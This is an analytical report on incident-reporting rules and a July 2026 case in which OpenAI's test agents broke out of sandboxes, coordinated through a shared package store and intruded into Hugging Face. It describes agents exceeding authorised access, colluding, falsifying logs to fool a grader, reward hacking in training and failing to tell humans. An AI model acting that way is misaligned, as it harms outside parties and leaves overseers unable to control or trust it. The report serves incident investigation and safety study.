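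| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for those models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A root cause analysis, including safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None, only a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies | In force since 1 January 2026 |
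| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None, only a similar short description | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

An amending law in July 2026 postponed the original EU Act's dates for high-risk systems. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers of these systems must report to the authorities, not to the public. California likewise exempts incident reports from its public records law.

The code of practice comes closest to requiring a causal finding. A company that signs it agrees to describe the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that produced them, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These requirements cover training and safeguards fairly well, but they don't explicitly require the company to say whether anyone there chose the behaviour.

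The American laws apply to developers of the most advanced models and are aimed at catastrophic risks. The refund assistant would probably fall outside all of these rules, no matter how many customers lost money. Any investigation would then depend on consumer law, a lawsuit or the shop's own decision to look into it.

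## A complete example: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The case is still a good one for showing the whole procedure, because two detailed reports describe it. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the three work for METR and one for Redwood Research.

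### From a blocked task to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can break into software. Each task names one weakness the agent must use. An agent that succeeds obtains secret text, which it submits as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access, but all the agents could fetch software from the same internal package store.

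From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Many that could not solve their tasks looked for workarounds. Some found they could leave one another notes in the package store, and over the next few days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. They gained administrator-level access to parts of those systems and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

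Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

The date of the first harm depends on which events are counted. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, but on 9 July agents had taken over a workspace that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research job used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site without permission. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity is connected to the July intrusion, so a timeline should list the three events separately.

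### What OpenAI chose

An investigator who suspects design would start with the task instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use only the named weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. This is strong evidence that nobody wanted the agents to break into another company.

Outsiders have to rely on that description because OpenAI's report omits the prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Companies can use ExploitGym's standard prompts or adapt them, so the standard text doesn't show what these agents received. A rule about which solutions count is also weaker than a rule about which systems an agent may access. Some agents inferred the stricter rule anyway, including one that reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server".

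Several of OpenAI's choices made the attack more likely. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents. It switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI therefore designed the model's persistence and the test without classifiers, but there is no sign that it designed the break-in.

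It is harder to tell how much the persistence training mattered. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the main model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that ran with reduced safeguards. These percentages don't show which model was more inclined to attack. If OpenAI launched 19 copies of the main model for every copy of Sol, the two were equally inclined. An investigator would need to know how many copies of each model ran, and to test a version of the main model without the persistence training.

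By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In June, security responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to communicate and reach other systems. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or how much it mattered.

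A finding about who knew what therefore has to distinguish the responders from their leaders. Nothing in either report suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Whether the decision to carry on in June was reckless or negligent depends on whether the people who made it recognised a danger to outsiders. Their messages from that day would be the best evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

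### Cheating that training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of the models' training runs and found that the models had earned rewards by cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website didn't let it set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded.

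OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that during one of them agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall frequency of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. OpenAI describes improvised communication as rare in training, so this rise probably started from a low level.

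The main model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the package store as a message board and a route to the internet. It may therefore have learned that looking for such a channel is useful. If so, the later test partly repeated a situation from its training.

The rewarded examples resemble a grader test, and the rising rates resemble a checkpoint test. Together they make a flawed objective plausible. But the rates could also rise because a model that gets better at finding flaws finds more of them, even if training doesn't reward it for looking. OpenAI also counts mild behaviour as cheating. Most cases involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and the company admits that the line between cheating and a clever shortcut is hard to draw.

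Nobody has published a more direct test, which would be to retrain a copy of the model after closing any loopholes that rewarded cheating. No training task is known to have rewarded breaking into a company, but rewards for smaller cheats may have led to the attack. If they did, the retrained copy should be less willing to attack.

### Tasks that no model had solved

According to OpenAI, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in the group gives

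*(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47*

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other task to appear on the board.

A difference this large is good evidence that being stuck contributed to the behaviour. But part of the difference may arise because stuck agents keep working after agents that solve their tasks have stopped, which gives them longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in.

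A matched control could distinguish the two. Investigators could give some agents solvable tasks and others unsolvable ones, with the same budgets, and compare how many had looked for a way to escape after the first hour, leaving out any task that an agent had solved by then. They could also give a third group unsolvable tasks and permission to report that a task can't be done. If that group didn't look for a way to escape, giving agents that permission would be a simple repair.

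The grader may also have passed attempts it shouldn't have. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the named weakness. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate is right, models passed at least 70 tasks by routes that shouldn't have counted. The estimate may be too high, but investigators could check by reading a sample of the successful transcripts.

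### The check that did not exist

The agents didn't need to attack anyone to get a high score. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without solving it, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted that text.

The agents kept working because the ExploitGym paper had led them to conclude that the grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the text another way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate, and broke into Hugging Face partly to learn how the expected check worked.

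This complicates the grader test. Suppose an investigator runs the real grader on two agents, one that submits the text at once and one that attacks Hugging Face first. Both agents pass. The grader is faulty because it accepts answers they didn't earn, but it doesn't favour the attack. To explain the attack, the investigator has to look at what the agents believed about the grader as well as how the grader actually worked.

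Investigators could test the effect of this belief by giving one group of agents the original instructions and truthfully telling another group that nobody checks how they obtained the text. If only the second group lost interest in Hugging Face, the imagined check would be a contributing cause. Telling agents about the lack of checks would be a poor fix, because they could then cheat without any effort.

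A wish for a high score doesn't explain everything either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help others. One was reluctant to give up its large remaining budget, but agreed after other agents pressed it. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused, unless it thought its score was already lost, as several did. Training in collaboration may explain this behaviour, as one OpenAI researcher suggested to the outside team, but testing that was outside the team's remit.

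### Warnings that did not stop the tests

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store. Around this time, an internal team sees forbidden internet access and use of a message board | OpenAI's report describes none |
| 27 June | A monitor detects agents scanning the research network. Responders trace this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
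| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the package store. Responders find that someone has gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilds the store, closes the known flaw and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitor detects unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the runs that day and find the link to Hugging Face the next |

The first missed alert may have been in May, if the team that noticed the behaviour had the power to act on it. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, is a clearer case because responders understood where the activity came from and let it continue.

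OpenAI tried to fix the problem in early July by removing a shared set of credentials and blocking the flaw that the agents had used, but this left other routes open. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents had reached the internet again through another weakness. They also found a new way to leave each other messages. A repair aimed at the message board might have worked better, but the leaders of the response didn't know how important the board was.

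The safeguards were in several different states:

- *Production classifiers and system prompts.* OpenAI had left them out on purpose.
- *The barrier to the internet.* Agents defeated it by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about.
- *Separation between agents.* It was absent in the package store, which did not keep one user's activity hidden from another.
- *Monitoring of chains of thought.* It was mostly absent from research work, because OpenAI had concentrated on agents that write code for its staff.
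- *Security monitoring.* It produced alerts, but in June the people who received them let the tests continue.

Safety training was present but weak. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But these doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none of these agents did.

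They also looked for agents that had mistaken the attack for part of the exercise and found none. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, so a similar mistake was a serious alternative explanation here. But the check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and a chain of thought can leave out what influenced an action.

### OpenAI's replays

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. It ran ExploitGym with a production harness and system prompt, and reports that the tendency to compromise systems outside the task "can drop over 100x". It also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it examined.

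OpenAI ran these replays itself and calls most of the results preliminary. It doesn't give a baseline rate or the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best case. It identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and as Codex's in another. It also doesn't name the model it tested. OpenAI had stopped all use of the main model by 25 July, so the results may come from a different one.

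Even if the hundredfold drop is accurate, it is hard to tell whether it would have prevented the break-in. If 700 attackers became 7 and nothing else changed, the break-in might still have happened, because one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. But with so few agents looking for ways to cheat, the message board might never have formed. To find out, investigators would have to run many agents together in a copy of the environment with no connection to real systems.

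The reviewer's result has a similar gap. In ordinary use, the reviewer either blocks a risky action or asks the user to approve it. No user was present in these tests, so the result depends on what the reviewer would have done instead of asking. The agents were also unusually persistent and would probably have tried something else after each block.

OpenAI also claims that its new chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to prevent it if the team had stopped the tests. But when staff received an alert in June, they didn't stop them. OpenAI has therefore added a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

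### Competing explanations of the attack

OpenAI explains the attack mainly as a search for solutions. It says the agents were trying to cheat by finding answers online, and attacked Hugging Face because it might host material relevant to their tasks.

The report by METR and Redwood's researchers instead says that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the grader. The researchers were firmer with Forlini, telling her that "the main reason" for the attack was "to learn how the scorer worked".

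The best evidence for their view is the order of events. The agents could produce the secret text for any task by 9 July, so they did not need to steal an answer when they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

The researchers also had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysts labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. At least 86 agents therefore got both labels, so the labels barely help to distinguish between the explanations. When the analysts chose one main motive for each agent, they chose interest in the grader for about 60% and interest in solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives often overlap. For example, an agent might want someone else's solution as a model for making its own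 answer look legitimate.

The two accounts also cover different periods. OpenAI looked back to spring, when agents in training were searching for missing files and answers. Wijk and colleagues studied almost nothing from before 7 July. Each account could be right about its own period. The agents may have started by searching for answers, then become more interested in the grader once they had a way to produce answers.

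Security specialists can offer a third explanation, that OpenAI got basic security wrong. Many jobs shared one set of credentials, supposedly isolated agents could write to a shared service, and the tests continued after an alert in June. On 19 July, agents also took over one of OpenAI's own machines through an already public flaw. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that separation, strong authentication and giving each program as little access as possible remain vital.

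But basic failures can't be the whole explanation. After OpenAI fixed some of them on 5 and 6 July, agents got out by finding another flaw that nobody had known about. Weak security also doesn't explain why the agents attacked, so this explanation is compatible with both of the others.

### How much the outside inquiry could establish

The outside team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only two days but invited the team back after it pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI also gave the team about $400,000 in computing credit. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and read agents' unedited chains of thought, which outsiders rarely see.

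The return visits changed the findings. The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The team discovered only then that agents had altered some of their own records.

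To test whether the larger set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its source. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a particular agent. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. This slightly overstates what the sample shows, since the Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. It is still a good check that other investigators could use whenever a company chooses which records they see.

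At least 96 of the transcripts contain false results that agents inserted to fool a grader they imagined. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they can't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts seem to conflict, although they may refer to different logs or periods. An investigator should ask for both sets of logs and compare them.

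Under the agreement, OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The team could say whether a removal mattered to its conclusions, and it says that none did except where the text notes it. But one removal concerns how the main model was trained and used, and the inquiry's scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. The outside report therefore can't confirm OpenAI's evidence about rewarded cheating or its replays. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

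They also couldn't use the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They could read what its copies had done, but couldn't rerun an agent with one belief or instruction changed. Their conclusions about motive therefore rest on what the agents wrote, which they couldn't test by experiment.

Another weakness was the use of AI models as analysts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the team used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. These copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For instance, when an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it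 lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model for at least part of the work would have been safer.

The researchers also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

### A graded finding

From the public evidence, a finding could look like this:

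| Contributing cause | Main evidence | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared package store let agents communicate and reach the internet | Both reports trace the messages and the outside connections to it | Very high | Logs showing that the attack depended on another route |
| Agents were stuck on unsolved tasks and had large budgets | Unsolved tasks were 47 times as likely to appear on the board, and agents with more time joined more often | High | Equal rates among agents with solvable tasks and the same budgets |
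| Staff continued or resumed tests after warnings | OpenAI's own account of 27 June and 7 July | High | Records showing that the warnings gave no sign of agents getting past controls |
| Training rewarded cheating and probing | Rewarded examples and rising rates, all reported by OpenAI | Medium | Copies retrained without those rewards that attack just as often |
| Agents wanted to satisfy a check that didn't exist | They could already produce the answers, and their reasoning often mentions the grader | Medium | Agents that attack just as often after learning that there is no check |
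| The tests lacked production prompts and reviewers | OpenAI's preliminary replays | Low to medium | Independent replays that show little difference |

The confidence in the third row applies to OpenAI's decisions, which the company had little reason to invent because they reflect badly on it. Confidence in training as a cause is lower because the evidence comes from one source with a stake in the conclusion, and nobody has run the retraining test. Confidence is lowest for the missing production safeguards because OpenAI has published too little about its replays for anyone to judge them.

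The finding should add that neither report contains evidence that anyone at OpenAI ordered or knowingly allowed the attack on Hugging Face. It should also list what remains untested: the effects of training in persistence and in collaboration, and what the responders understood in June.

This finding is based on the two reports as they stood on 26 August 2026. OpenAI said then that it was still reviewing how it responds to warning signs in training and testing, so the finding needs a date and a check against anything the company has released since. The most useful new information would be the exact prompt, the number of copies of each model that ran, the full results of the replays, and the responders' messages from 27 June.
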